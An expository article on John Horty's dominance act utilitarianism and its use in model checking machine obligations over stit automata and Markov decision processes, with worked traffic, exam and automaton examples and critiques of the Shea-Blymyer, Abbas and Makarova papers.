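# Dominance act utilitarianism and the model checking of obligations over Markov decision processes

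## What must a logic of obligation say about a machine that acts under uncertainty?

Dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) is a formal logic for working out what an agent ought to do from how good or bad its possible futures are. The philosopher John Horty developed it within deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Since 2020, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas, later joined by Alena Makarova, all at Oregon State University, have been developing programs that use DAU to check whether a machine has a given obligation. The programs work from a model of the machine, which might be a self-driving car's controller or a robot trained by trial and error.

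Dominance act utilitarianism assigns a number to each possible future and derives obligations from which actions do best by those numbers. The numbers could measure human welfare or minutes saved in traffic. Despite its name, the logic commits its users to no particular ethical framework, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noted in 2022 in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*.

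### Four statements about a car

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, start from four sentences that are easy to run together:

- The car will change lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

Ending up in the next lane, acting to get there, being able to change lanes, and being obliged to change lanes are all different. A car that hits a slippery patch may end up in the next lane without having done anything to get there. A car may be able to change lanes but stay where it is. And a car that ought to change lanes may fail to, by choice or because it can't.

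Engineers who verify software would most naturally use temporal logic here, but its operator □ cannot stand for "ought". In temporal logic, □p means that p holds at every moment from now on or, more generally, that p is necessary, so p follows from □p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* treats this rule of inference as the mark of "alethic", or truth-implying, necessity. If □ meant "ought", the rule would imply that whatever ought to happen does happen. □stop therefore cannot express "the car ought to stop at the stop sign", which can be true even when the car runs the sign.

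The problem gets worse after a violation. □p together with "not p" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement. So once a car has run the stop sign, the logic implies that it ought to brake, that it ought to accelerate, and that it ought to turn left. Shea-Blymyer (2021) makes the point with possible worlds in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*. If the car stops in every accessible world, there is no accessible world in which it breaks the norm.

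This argument has a limit, because an engineer can still write □stop as a requirement, run the car, and report a failure when the formula is false. But the logic has no sentence that is true exactly when the car ought to have stopped and didn't. The "ought" lies outside the logic, in the engineer's decision to treat the formula as a requirement. Neufeld, whose dissertation concerns norms in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), also finds linear temporal logic, the standard temporal logic of software verification, too limited for normative reasoning, but the dissertation includes a method for writing specifications in that logic that reflect the constraints of certain normative systems.

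The classic repair is Standard Deontic Logic, which grew out of Georg von Wright's work of 1951. In this logic, "it ought to be that p" means that p holds in all ideal worlds, where everyone meets every obligation. The actual world need not be ideal, so p can be obligatory and false. That fixes the stop sign problem, but the logic still doesn't represent agents. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case about the agent, and that a logic needs an account of action to distinguish the two.

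### Branching time and seeing to it

Horty's account of action represents time as a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later. A moment may have several possible futures but only a single past, meaning that if two moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. A history is a complete, endless branch of the tree, and H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m. Because the future is open at m, a claim about the future is true or false only relative to a pair of a moment and a history, written m/h.

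An action is then the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. Each history in H(m) belongs to exactly one of the actions open to an agent at m.

Two operators express agency. The first is cstit, short for "Chellas sees to it that", after the logician Brian Chellas. The formula [α cstit: A] means that the agent α makes sure of A, whatever else happens. It is true at m/h if A holds on every history in the action that contains h. The second, dstit or "deliberative" stit, also requires that A fail on at least one history through m, so that A could have been false.

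Suppose a car at moment m can either stay in its lane or steer left. The road is slippery, and a car that stays may slide across anyway. Rain is certain. Four histories pass through m:

| History | Action | Car ends up in the left lane | It rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | stay | yes, by sliding | yes |
| h2 | stay | no | yes |
| h3 | steer left | yes, and the car behind brakes | yes |
| h4 | steer left | yes, and the car behind keeps its speed | yes |

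On h3 the car sees to it, in both senses, that it ends up in the left lane. Steering left leaves only h3 and h4 possible, and the car ends up in the left lane on both, but it does not on h2, so this outcome was not inevitable. On h1 the car also ends up in the left lane, but it does not see to it that it does, because staying leaves h2 possible as well.

The operators give different results for rain. Because it rains on every history, the car "sees to it" that it rains under the first definition, whichever action it takes, but never does under the second.

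The tree also distinguishes the other two statements. "The car can change lanes" is true at m even on h2, because an action available at m guarantees the left lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treated "will" as possibility in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and as necessity a year later. The tree allows a third reading that fits better, in which "will" means truth on the history that actually unfolds. Being in the left lane is possible at m but not necessary, and it will happen if that history is h1, h3 or h4.

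In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas defined "ought" with cstit only, for simplicity, even though cstit credits the car with the rain. The table shows a problem with dstit that this choice avoids. On h3 the car deliberately sees to it that it is in the left lane, but it does not deliberately see to it that "it is in the left lane or it rains", because that weaker claim was bound to be true. So under dstit an agent can bring something about without bringing about even its obvious logical consequences, which cannot happen under cstit. However, defining "ought" with cstit means that anything inevitable also counts as something the agent ought to ensure, which will matter when a program lists a machine's obligations.

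In DAU, an agent ought to ensure whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. An action is dominated if some other action is better whatever the other agents do. Suppose steering left is the car's only undominated action at m. Then at m the car ought to see to it that it ends up in the left lane. This obligation holds on every history through m, including h2, on which the car stays put and does not reach the left lane. The obligation and its violation can therefore both hold without contradiction, which was not possible with □.

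### Two conditions on choice

A tree with actions drawn on it can still describe something incoherent, so stit models have to meet two further conditions.

The condition of no choice between undivided histories requires that if two histories still share a moment later than m, every action at m must contain both or neither. In the table, h3 and h4 differ only in what the car behind does. If they split a second after m, the car in front cannot choose between them at m. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) points out that the condition cannot be expressed in the basic stit logic, which has no vocabulary for time.

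Independence of agents concerns several agents who act at the same moment. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains informally that no agent's action can deprive another agent of a choice. *A completeness result for implicit justification stit logic* (2017) gives the exact version, which is that any combination of available actions, one for each agent, has at least one history in common.

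This constrains how a modeller may describe traffic. For example, two cars might be beside a gap with room for only one. Suppose each car has an action "occupy the gap" that leaves only histories in which it is in the gap and the other car is not. The two actions then share no history, so the model breaks the condition. The modeller has to write "steer for the gap" instead and include a history in which both cars steer for the gap and collide.

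*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) misstates the independence condition as a non-empty intersection of two agents' sets of available actions. Taken literally, this requires the agents to share an action, K. Suppose α also has another action, K′. An agent's own actions never overlap, so K′ and K have no history in common, and α cannot do K′ while the other agent does K. Independence requires this combination to be possible. The printed formula is therefore compatible with independence only when neither agent has more than one available action. The error does no harm in Makarova and Abbas's own work, where a single agent chooses and all others are part of an uncertain environment.

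### Markov decision processes

The tree so far has no probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses a model that includes them, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state.

In a simple two-state example, a car is either behind a truck or on clear road. Behind the truck, it can wait, which always leaves it there, or try to pass, which gets it to clear road with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it behind the truck. Once on clear road, it stays there. The car earns a reward of 1 for each step behind the truck and 2 for each step on clear road.

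Since the process never ends, the total reward would be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward t steps ahead counts for 0.9^t of its face value, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. Clear road is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Behind the truck, a car that always waits collects 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. For a car that always tries to pass, the value v satisfies

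v = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × v),

which gives v = 15.4 / 0.82, or about 18.78.

A policy is Bellman-optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Always passing meets this test. Waiting one step and then always passing yields 1 + 0.9 × 18.78, about 17.90, which is less than the 18.78 from always passing.

Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how the system moves between states, and the process becomes the induced Markov chain. For the passing car, this chain moves from the truck to clear road with probability 0.8 and stays at the truck with probability 0.2, and clear road leads only to itself.

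Applying a stit logic to an MDP requires unrolling the MDP into a tree, in which each moment must record the whole path that led to it, including the actions. In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identified a moment with only a state and a time, and the truck example shows why that is too little. At step 2 the car may be on clear road because its first attempt to pass succeeded or because its second did, so a single moment for both cases would have two different pasts. Waiting and a failed attempt to pass also both leave the car behind the truck at step 1. If they led to the same moment, histories from different actions would still be undivided, and the model would violate the first condition on choice. The later paper by Makarova and Abbas comes closer by giving a state a new place in the tree each time the process visits it.

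### What the formulas mean and what a model checker does

In DAU, the content of an obligation, which is the statement the agent ought to make true, is written in CTL*, a temporal logic for branching futures. CTL* has operators that describe a single path: X for "at the next step", ◇ for "eventually", □ for "always" and U for "until". It also has two quantifiers over paths, ∀ for "on every path" and ∃ for "on at least one". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example ∃Xp ∧ ∀◇□p, which means that p holds at the next step on some path, and that every path eventually reaches a point from which p always holds.

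PCTL, the probabilistic counterpart, replaces CTL*'s quantifiers with bounds on probability. The formula P≥0.5(¬pit U goal) is true in a state if the paths from that state that reach the goal without first entering the pit have a total probability of at least 0.5.

In the chain of the passing car, the CTL* formula ∀◇clear, which requires the car to reach clear road on every path, is false because on one path every attempt fails and the car stays behind the truck forever. The probability of that path is the limit of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × ⋯, which is zero, so the PCTL formula P≥1(◇clear), which requires the car to reach clear road with probability 1, is true. A machine with unreliable actuators often cannot meet the CTL* standard, and this is one good reason to include probabilities in the content of an obligation.

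Evaluating a PCTL formula requires either a Markov chain or a convention about policies. When an MDP's policy has not been fixed, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count a probability bound as true only if it holds under every possible policy. For example, P≥0.8(X clear) means that the road is clear at the next step with probability at least 0.8. This is false for a car behind the truck, because the car could wait and waiting doesn't meet the bound, but it is true in the Markov chain induced by passing.

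A model checker is a program that decides whether a given model satisfies a given formula. It covers every run of the model, whereas testing covers only a sample. For ◇clear, it first assigns probability 1 to clear road itself and probability 0 to every state from which clear road can't be reached. It then solves equations for the remaining states. Behind the truck, under the passing policy, the probability x of ever getting clear satisfies x = 0.8 + 0.2x, so x = 1. The zeros must be assigned first because the equation for a car that always waits is x = x, which any number solves, and only the search for reachable states shows that the right answer is 0. When one formula contains another, the checker evaluates the inner one first and labels the states where it holds.

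Makarova and Abbas say that an agent in an MDP has an obligation if the chain induced by the optimal policy satisfies the obligation's content. Passing is optimal, and in its chain P≥0.8(X clear) holds behind the truck. The car therefore ought, when behind the truck, to see to it that the road has at least a 0.8 probability of being clear at the next step. A car that waits has this obligation too but doesn't meet it.

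### Where the logic came from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action*, Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account of action in 1969. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) notes that his operator, unlike today's cstit, came without independence of agents. Nuel Belnap and his collaborators built stit theory proper. An early landmark was Belnap and Michael Perloff's 1988 paper, and Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* followed in 1995. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) combined Belnap and Perloff's treatment of action, which was based on Arthur Prior's logic of an open future, with a dominance ordering from decision theory. Horty's 2001 book developed the result at length.

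All of this earlier work was philosophy, and its models were trees small enough to draw on a page. The Oregon State work began in 2020 with traffic rules for self-driving cars and an algorithm for checking DAU obligations on automata with weighted transitions. It added expected act utilitarianism (EAU) in 2022, which ranks actions by expected utility and so applies to MDPs. A method for improving a policy under a constraint followed in 2025.

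The truck example leaves three questions open. The first is what it means for a policy to satisfy an obligation, since a policy determines the action at every future step and the operators above apply only to the current action. The second is how the checks scale, since a two-state model can be solved by hand but a real controller may have millions of states. The third is how to obtain obligations from an existing controller. Rewards of 1 and 2 were enough to oblige the car to try to pass the truck, which the person who chose them may not have intended.

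## How does dominance act utilitarianism derive an obligation from values?

Dominance act utilitarianism uses a number assigned to each history to determine what an agent ought to ensure. To do this, it has to rank actions, which is difficult because an action is a set of histories, and some of them may be much better than others.

### Values and the best histories

Each history h is assigned a number, Value(h), as a whole, so the number stays the same as time passes and only the set of histories that remain possible shrinks. All agents share the same numbers, which means that everyone in the system works towards a common goal. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas called this a simplifying assumption, but thought it reasonable for traffic in which all cars follow the same rules to avoid collisions.

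Assigning a single value to each history is less reasonable when two drivers both want the same gap. The philosopher Paul Bartha, in a 2002 review of Horty's book, objected that a single value per history cannot represent conflict between one agent's interest and the common good. Such a model appears unable to represent the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Bartha would let the values differ from agent to agent.

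An older analysis of obligation, going back to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, equates what an agent ought to do with what ought to be the case about the agent. In a tree of histories with values already assigned, this means that an agent ought to see to something if the agent sees to it on all the best histories.

Horty's gambling problem is a counterexample to the older analysis. An agent has 5 dollars and can keep them or bet them. A winning bet leaves the agent with 10 dollars and a losing bet with nothing, so there are three histories, with values 10, 0 and 5. The agent bets and wins in the best history, so according to the older analysis the agent ought to bet. This conclusion does not depend on the odds, and would be the same if the chance of winning were one in a million.

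Bartha noticed that the example counts only the gambler's money. If the bookmaker's money counts equally, every dollar one of them wins is a dollar the other loses, so all three histories are equally good and the supposed obligation to bet disappears. But the example is easy to repair. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might give everyone cheap energy or might end in a nuclear disaster. Again, nobody can bring about the best history by choice alone.

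### Comparing actions

Since the agent can choose to bet but can't choose to win, Horty ranks actions instead of single histories. The first step is an ordering of sets of histories. For two sets Z and Y,

Z ≤ Y if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in Z and every h′ in Y.

Z ≤ Y means that the worst history in Y is at least as good as the best history in Z. Y is strictly better than Z, written Z < Y, if Z ≤ Y holds and Y ≤ Z does not. For example, a set with values 0 and 1 is strictly better than a set with values 0 and 0. The bet, with values 10 and 0, is neither better nor worse than keeping the money, with value 5.

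Paul McNamara, another reviewer of Horty's book, pointed out that under this ordering a set is as good as itself only if all its histories have the same value. The bet, for example, is not as good as itself. This oddity does not affect the obligations, which depend only on strict comparisons.

Applied directly to actions, the ordering would be too cautious. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes on stit logic from Ruhr University Bochum, shows this with a student who can study or slack before an exam while an administrator chooses a tough or an easy examiner. The following values fit the story:

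| | Tough examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Student studies | 4 | 8 |
| Student slacks | 1 | 6 |

Studying can turn out worse (4) than slacking (6), so neither set of histories is at least as good as the other. But studying is better than slacking whether the examiner is tough or easy. This reasoning by cases is called sure-thing reasoning, and Horty builds it into the definition.

The cases are the background states of an agent α at a moment m, where each background state S is the set of histories left open by one combination of actions by all the other agents. An action K′ weakly dominates K, written K ⪯ K′, if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every background state S. It strictly dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ⪯ K′ holds and K′ ⪯ K does not. The comparison relies on independence of agents, since without it K ∩ S might be empty, and an empty set would satisfy every comparison.

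Strict dominance doesn't require an improvement in every state. If both entries in the easy examiner's column were 6, studying would still strictly dominate slacking, because it would be better with the tough examiner and no worse with the easy one.

Only the other agents' choices count as cases because reasoning by cases is safe only if the action has no influence on which case obtains. Horty assumes that this holds for choices that other agents make at the same moment. The course notes illustrate the problem with a second exam example, adapted from Horty, in which the cases are passing and failing. A student who slacks gets 6 for passing and 2 for failing, while a student who studies gets 4 and 0. Slacking is better in both cases because the student enjoys the time off, so sure-thing reasoning recommends it. But this reasoning ignores that studying makes passing more likely. With invented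 chances of passing of 0.8 for a student who studies and 0.1 for one who slacks, *Session 10* gives studying an expected value of 3.2 and slacking 2.4.

Under this restriction, an action can fail to dominate even if it is better under every outcome of a random event. Suppose a random draw replaces the administrator in the first exam example. The values are the same, and studying is still better with either examiner. But a random draw is not an agent, so there is now only one background state, and the comparison is between {4, 8} and {1, 6}. Studying no longer dominates. To make it dominate again, a modeller has to treat the draw as an agent with two actions. The same applies to ice, fog and sensor noise in a model of a car.

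### The ought

An action is optimal for α at m if no other action available to α at m strictly dominates it. The ought follows in one line:

⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K,

where |A| is the set of histories through m on which A is true. In the first exam example studying is the only optimal action, so the student ought to see to it that the student studies.

When an agent has several optimal actions, its obligations cover only what those actions have in common. In another exercise from the course notes, Rick and Morty are organizing a party, and each can invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The outcome is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they both invite the same one, 1 if only one of them sends an invitation and 0 if neither does. For Rick, inviting either guest strictly dominates doing nothing. Neither invitation dominates the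 other, because inviting A is better if Morty invites B, and inviting B is better if Morty invites A. Rick therefore ought to invite A or B, but has no obligation to invite either guest in particular. The same is true of Morty. If both invite A, they each meet their individual obligations, but the outcome is worth only 2. Horty also defines obligations for groups, and as a group Rick and Morty ought to ensure that both guests are invited.

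The gambling problem has the same structure. Neither betting nor keeping the money dominates the other, because the bet might pay 10, which is better than keeping the money, or 0, which is worse. Both actions are therefore optimal, and the agent's only obligation is the empty one to either bet or keep the money.

The one-line definition needs a finite number of actions, since otherwise there may be no optimal action. Suppose a donor can give any whole number of coins, and more is always better. No gift is optimal, because a larger one is always possible, so "every optimal action guarantees A" is true for any A, including a contradiction. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) restates Horty's more general clause for such cases. For A to be obligatory, every action K that does not guarantee A must be strictly dominated by some action K′ that does, and every action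 that weakly dominates K′ must guarantee A too. Under this clause, for every whole number n, the donor ought to give more than n coins, although no gift can meet all these obligations at once.

In finite models, the definition implies that an agent can always do what it ought to do, because every optimal action fulfils the obligation. It also implies that two agents never have contradictory obligations. If α ought to ensure A and β ought to ensure "not A", then by independence of agents, an optimal action of α's and an optimal action of β's would share a history, and A would be both true and false on it.

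### The objection that dominance is mostly silent

McNamara's main objection to Horty's theory is that it yields far too few obligations. Suppose someone has promised to be at an appointment and can get there only by driving, but at every junction another driver could run a red light and kill them. If arriving safely is worth 10, staying at home 0 and dying on the way −100, then in the background state in which someone runs the light, staying at home is better than driving. Driving therefore doesn't dominate staying at home, however unlikely that state is, so under the theory the person has no obligation to keep the appointment. The same argument applies to most promises.

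By McNamara's account, Horty accepted a weak theory and avoided expected values because he thought that probabilities of outcomes, especially outcomes that depend on other people's choices, are often unavailable or meaningless. Horty took the dominance ordering from the study of choice under uncertainty, in which the agent knows what could happen but not how likely it is. McNamara grants that dominance may be the right standard for someone who knows only that. But drivers know more, even without numerical probabilities for red-light runners, and don't treat every junction as a complete unknown. McNamara concludes that people rely on something stronger than dominance that isn't expected value either, and doesn't claim to know what it is. Bentzen (2011) offers one candidate, a generalization of Horty's ought in which agents can trust one another.

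The appointment example raises two problems. First, driving doesn't dominate staying at home. Second, even if it did, the agent would have no obligation to arrive, because driving doesn't guarantee arrival and an agent ought to ensure only what its optimal actions guarantee. Ranking actions by expected utility, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later did, can solve the first problem but not the second. Solving the second requires changing the content of the obligation to something like "arrive with probability at least 0.99".

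A cautious ranking still has some merit. If another method always ranks a strictly dominating action above the one it dominates, the actions it ranks highest are not strictly dominated. Those actions are therefore also optimal in Horty's sense, and they guarantee whatever the agent ought to ensure under DAU. Such a method can add obligations to those Horty derives, but it can't remove any.

### Conditional obligation and permission

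Some obligations apply only under a condition, and the hard cases are those where the condition is itself a violation. Shea-Blymyer uses a standard example about holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Suppose the owner has three actions, each with a single history. An unpainted fence has value 7, a white fence 8 and no fence 9. The only optimal action is to have no fence, so the owner ought to ensure that there is none.

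To find out what the owner ought to do given a fence, let X be the set of histories with a fence and go through the definition again inside X. Only actions with at least one history in X remain in the running. K′ weakly dominates K given X if K ∩ S ∩ X ≤ K′ ∩ S ∩ X for every background state S, and the strict and optimal versions follow as before. Then

⊙([α cstit: A]/φ) is true if K ⊆ |A| for every action K that is optimal given the histories on which φ holds.

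If there is a fence, a white one has a value of 8 and an unpainted one 7, so the owner ought to ensure that it is white. This conditional obligation holds at the same moment as the obligation to have no fence, and the two do not contradict each other.

An ordinary "if ... then" cannot express a conditional obligation. Suppose "if there is a fence, the owner ought to ensure a white fence" uses the unconditional ⊙ in its second half. On the history with the unpainted fence, the first half is true but the second is false, because ⊙ is evaluated over all three actions and the best of them leaves no fence to paint. The sentence is therefore false on the history where the owner needs the advice.

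If every cottage comes with a fence, the third action is no longer available. The obligation to have no fence also disappears, because no action could meet it. Shea-Blymyer counts this as a flaw that DAU shares with other deontic logics, since people can reason about norms they have no way of meeting. DAU also can't express a real moral dilemma, in which two obligations exclude each other. In this example, though, DAU still gives the same practical advice. A white fence has value 8 and a fence that isn't white has value 7, so the owner now has an unconditional obligation to ensure that the fence is white.

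McNamara mentions that Horty showed a widely accepted form of sure-thing reasoning to fail for conditional obligations, and the second exam example illustrates the failure. Slacking beats studying by 6 to 4 if the student passes and by 2 to 0 if the student fails, so the student ought to slack given a pass and ought to slack given a fail. But without a condition, the possible values are {6, 2} for slacking and {4, 0} for studying. Neither action dominates, so the student has no obligation to slack. This is welcome because it stops the bad argument for slacking from returning through conditional obligations.

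Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation. P[α cstit: A] is defined as ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A], which means that at least one optimal action leaves A possible. Conditional permission is defined in the same way, using the conditional ought.

In 2021, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain the formula as meaning that α can ensure A without violating any obligation, but this is stronger than what the formula states. For the gambler, betting is optimal and leaves winning possible, so the formula gives the gambler permission to see to it that the bet wins, even though the gambler can't ensure a win. The explanation would fit a different formula, one that requires some optimal action to guarantee A. The difference matters when a designer writes a permission into a specification. "The car may merge" seems to guarantee that there is an acceptable way to merge, but the formula guarantees only that some acceptable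 action doesn't rule merging out.

### How obligations pass from one moment to the next

A machine that runs for hours needs to know what becomes of an obligation after it has acted. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered several patterns, with time moving in steps so that each history has a next moment after m. Two of them look obvious and are wrong:

- If α ought now to ensure that φ holds next, then at the next moment α ought to ensure φ.
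- If α ought now to ensure that φ holds eventually, does not ensure it now, but will still be able to at the next moment, then at the next moment α ought to ensure that φ holds eventually.

They refuted each pattern with a separate small tree, but one example refutes both. A van has to cross a bridge before a storm. Crossing at once is worth 10. If the van waits, the storm arrives, and the van can then either cross in the storm, worth 3, or stay where it is for good, worth 5. At the first moment, the possible values are {10} for crossing and {3, 5} for waiting, so the van ought to cross at once. It therefore ought to ensure that it eventually reaches the far side, and also that, from the next moment, it eventually reaches it.

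If the van waits, it could still get across, but staying is now the better action. It therefore no longer has an obligation to get to the far side, and ought to ensure that it never does. Both patterns fail, as they should, because the storm has changed what is best.

In the example the van acted against its obligation. If the agent acts optimally, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show, the first pattern becomes valid. They write a* for "the action that α takes is optimal", and the pattern is

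⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a* ⟹ X⊙[α cstit: φ].

The proof has a gap. It shows that φ is true at the next moment on the history that unfolds, then treats this as satisfying the definition of the obligation, which concerns every history in every optimal action. The gap is easy to close. Let K be the optimal action the agent takes and m⁺ the next moment. All histories through m⁺ are undivided at m, so they all belong to K. Since K guarantees Xφ, φ is true at m⁺ on every one of them. Every action at m⁺, including the optimal ones, therefore guarantees φ, so the agent ought to ensure φ.

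The completed proof establishes more than the pattern does, with an awkward consequence. If every action at m⁺ guarantees φ, even the worst ones do. The agent therefore inherits an obligation that it cannot violate, because φ is already bound to be true. The van that has crossed at once "ought" to ensure that it gets to the far side, even though it is already there. The proof doesn't need the earlier obligation, so any action that guarantees Xφ has the same result, whether or not it is optimal.

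The operator ⊙ cannot express an obligation that the agent must meet by choosing well several times in a row, because it evaluates one action and leaves all later choices open, including the agent's own. For example, if the van could turn back halfway across the bridge, driving onto the bridge would not guarantee arrival, so the van would have had no obligation to ensure arrival in the first place. Horty's last chapter sketches an extension to sequences of actions, and strategic obligations, which concern a whole policy, address the same problem for Markov decision processes.

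The other valid patterns have the same limitation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas motivate one of them with a person who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If the person doesn't visit today, it is natural to say they ought to visit tomorrow. The pattern is valid for an agent who acts optimally, but an optimal action that rules out a visit today must guarantee a visit tomorrow, so the agent has no decision left to make tomorrow.

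They also give a version that doesn't require optimal behavior but places a condition on the model. Whenever the agent has ruled out a visit today and could still guarantee one tomorrow, all of tomorrow's optimal actions must guarantee the visit. In this version the agent can violate tomorrow's obligation, as one would want. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the agent doesn't visit today and still could tomorrow, the condition implies tomorrow's obligation without using the original obligation to visit today or tomorrow.

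In DAU, the obligations in force at the next moment depend on the values of the histories that remain, not on the earlier obligation. Sometimes this works well. In the 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car behind a slower one, where every history in which it stays in its lane is better than every history in which it pulls out into oncoming traffic. The car therefore ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, its best option is then to return to its lane, and it acquires a new obligation to do so.

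### Axioms and mechanised proofs

Logicians also want to know which statements about ⊙ are true in every tree. According to Shea-Blymyer's survey, Murakami's *Utilitarian deontic logic* (2004) gave a finite list of axioms for a version of DAU without time or conditional obligations. It also showed that this version is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is satisfiable. *Toward ethical robots via mechanized deontic logic* (Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, 2005) then turned this version into a system of natural deduction that a computer can run. Murakami also argued that the simplified logic is essentially Standard Deontic Logic and so shares its paradoxes. One paradox is that a car that ought to stop also ought to "stop or speed up". This follows from the definition of ⊙, because any action that guarantees that the car stops also guarantees that it stops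 or speeds up.

Van Berkel and Lyon added time. Under their axioms, whatever is inevitable is obligatory, an agent can do what it ought to do, and an obligation that holds on one history through a moment holds on all of them. If every available action that guarantees A also guarantees B, an agent obligated to ensure A is also obligated to ensure B. They proved that the axioms yield exactly the formulas true in all utilitarian models, though their models let the value vary along a history. They also proved that the same formulas are true in all models without numbers, in which each agent has some ideal choices at each moment.

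The general laws of ⊙ are thus the same whether the ideal choices come from utilities or from a written list. A theorem prover can use these laws to work out what follows from a set of obligations or whether the set is consistent, but not to find out which obligations a particular car has, because that depends on the car's actions and the values of its histories.

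## How can dominance obligations be checked on a finite model?

The tree of a machine's possible futures is infinite, so a program cannot check every branch. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2021 algorithm works on a finite automaton that generates the tree. It uses the automaton's weights to find the optimal actions and an ordinary model checker for the remaining steps. A positive result means that the machine has the obligation, though it may not meet it.

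### Stit automata

A stit automaton has a finite set of states, including one initial state, and a finite set of actions. Each transition between states has an action and a numerical weight. Each state is labeled with the basic statements that are true in it. Several transitions out of the same state can have the same action, in which case the automaton does not specify which one occurs or assign them probabilities.

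An accumulation function λ turns the endless sequence of weights along a history, w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, into the value of that history. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give three examples:

- The minimum is the smallest weight in the sequence.
- The discounted sum is w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + ⋯, where γ lies between 0 and 1.
- The long-run average is the limit of the average of the first n weights as n grows.

The minimum suits a quantity such as time to collision, where a history's value depends on its most dangerous moment. Plain addition doesn't work because, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noted in 2020, positive weights would make every future infinitely good and therefore ideal.

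Unrolling the automaton produces a stit model. The initial state becomes the root moment, and the actions available in that state become the agent's actions there. Each transition adds a new moment, from which the process repeats. An infinite run of the automaton is a history, and λ gives its value. Two different actions from the same state cannot lead to the same next state, because that would violate the condition of no choice between undivided histories. To represent such a case, modellers must make two copies of the next state.

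### Does it matter when the machine reaches a state?

A controller returns to the same states repeatedly, so its designer would like to check an obligation once per state rather than once per visit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved that one check per state is enough for the discounted sum and the long-run average.

Suppose a car reaches a state after i steps, having collected a discounted total of c. A history worth V from that state onwards is worth c + γⁱV overall. Since c and γⁱ are the same for every continuation, and γⁱ is positive, ranking histories by overall value gives the same order as ranking them by V. Under the long-run average, the first i steps contribute nothing in the limit, so the order is also unchanged.

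The result doesn't extend to the minimum. Suppose that in some state a car can brake, which keeps the time to collision at 3 seconds or more, or coast, which lets it fall to 2. A car that starts in this state ought to brake. But if the car came within 1 second of a collision on the way there, every history through the present moment has a minimum of 1. Braking and coasting are then equally good, so the car has no obligation to brake, or to avoid any other near miss that is no worse than the first.

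### Algorithm 1, step by step

The definition of ⊙ requires every optimal action to guarantee the content of the obligation. Algorithm 1 therefore finds the actions it classifies as optimal and tests whether each one guarantees that content.

For each action K available in the initial state, the algorithm builds an automaton whose runs are exactly those runs of the original that begin with K. It copies the original and deletes every action except K from the copy's initial state. It then attaches the complete original, and any transition that would return to the copy's initial state goes to the original instead. This restricts only the first choice of action, even in runs that return to the initial state.

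The algorithm then computes the lowest value ℓ and the highest value u of any run that begins with K. It discards K if some other action's ℓ is greater than K's u. For each remaining action, it uses a CTL* checker to test whether the content holds on every run that begins with that action. If the content fails on any of these runs, the algorithm returns "no".

The content of an obligation can also be a statement about agency, such as [α dstit: φ]. The algorithm then also checks that φ is not inevitable, because an agent cannot deliberately see to something that would happen anyway.

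The following automaton describes a car coming up behind a cyclist. Its weights are times to collision in seconds, and λ is the minimum.

| State | Action | Next state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | follow | behind | 6 |
| start | pass wide | clear | 7 |
| start | pass wide | oncoming | 3 |
| start | squeeze past | close | 2 |
| start | squeeze past | very close | 1 |
| behind | follow | behind | 5 |
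| oncoming | pull back | behind | 4 |
| close | drive on | clear | 7 |
| very close | drive on | clear | 7 |
| clear | drive on | clear | 7 |

A car that follows meets a weight of 6 and then 5 forever, so its interval is [5, 5]. Passing wide is worth 7 if the road is clear and 3 if there is oncoming traffic, which gives [3, 7]. Squeezing past gives [1, 2]. The highest lower end is 5, from following. The algorithm discards squeezing past because its upper end, 2, is below 5, and it keeps following and passing wide.

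Let "near" be true in the states close and very close. The formula X¬near, "not near the cyclist at the next step", holds on every run that begins with following or passing wide, so the car ought to ensure it. The car has no obligation to get past the cyclist, because following doesn't guarantee that. It also has no obligation to stay behind, because passing wide may take it to clear road.

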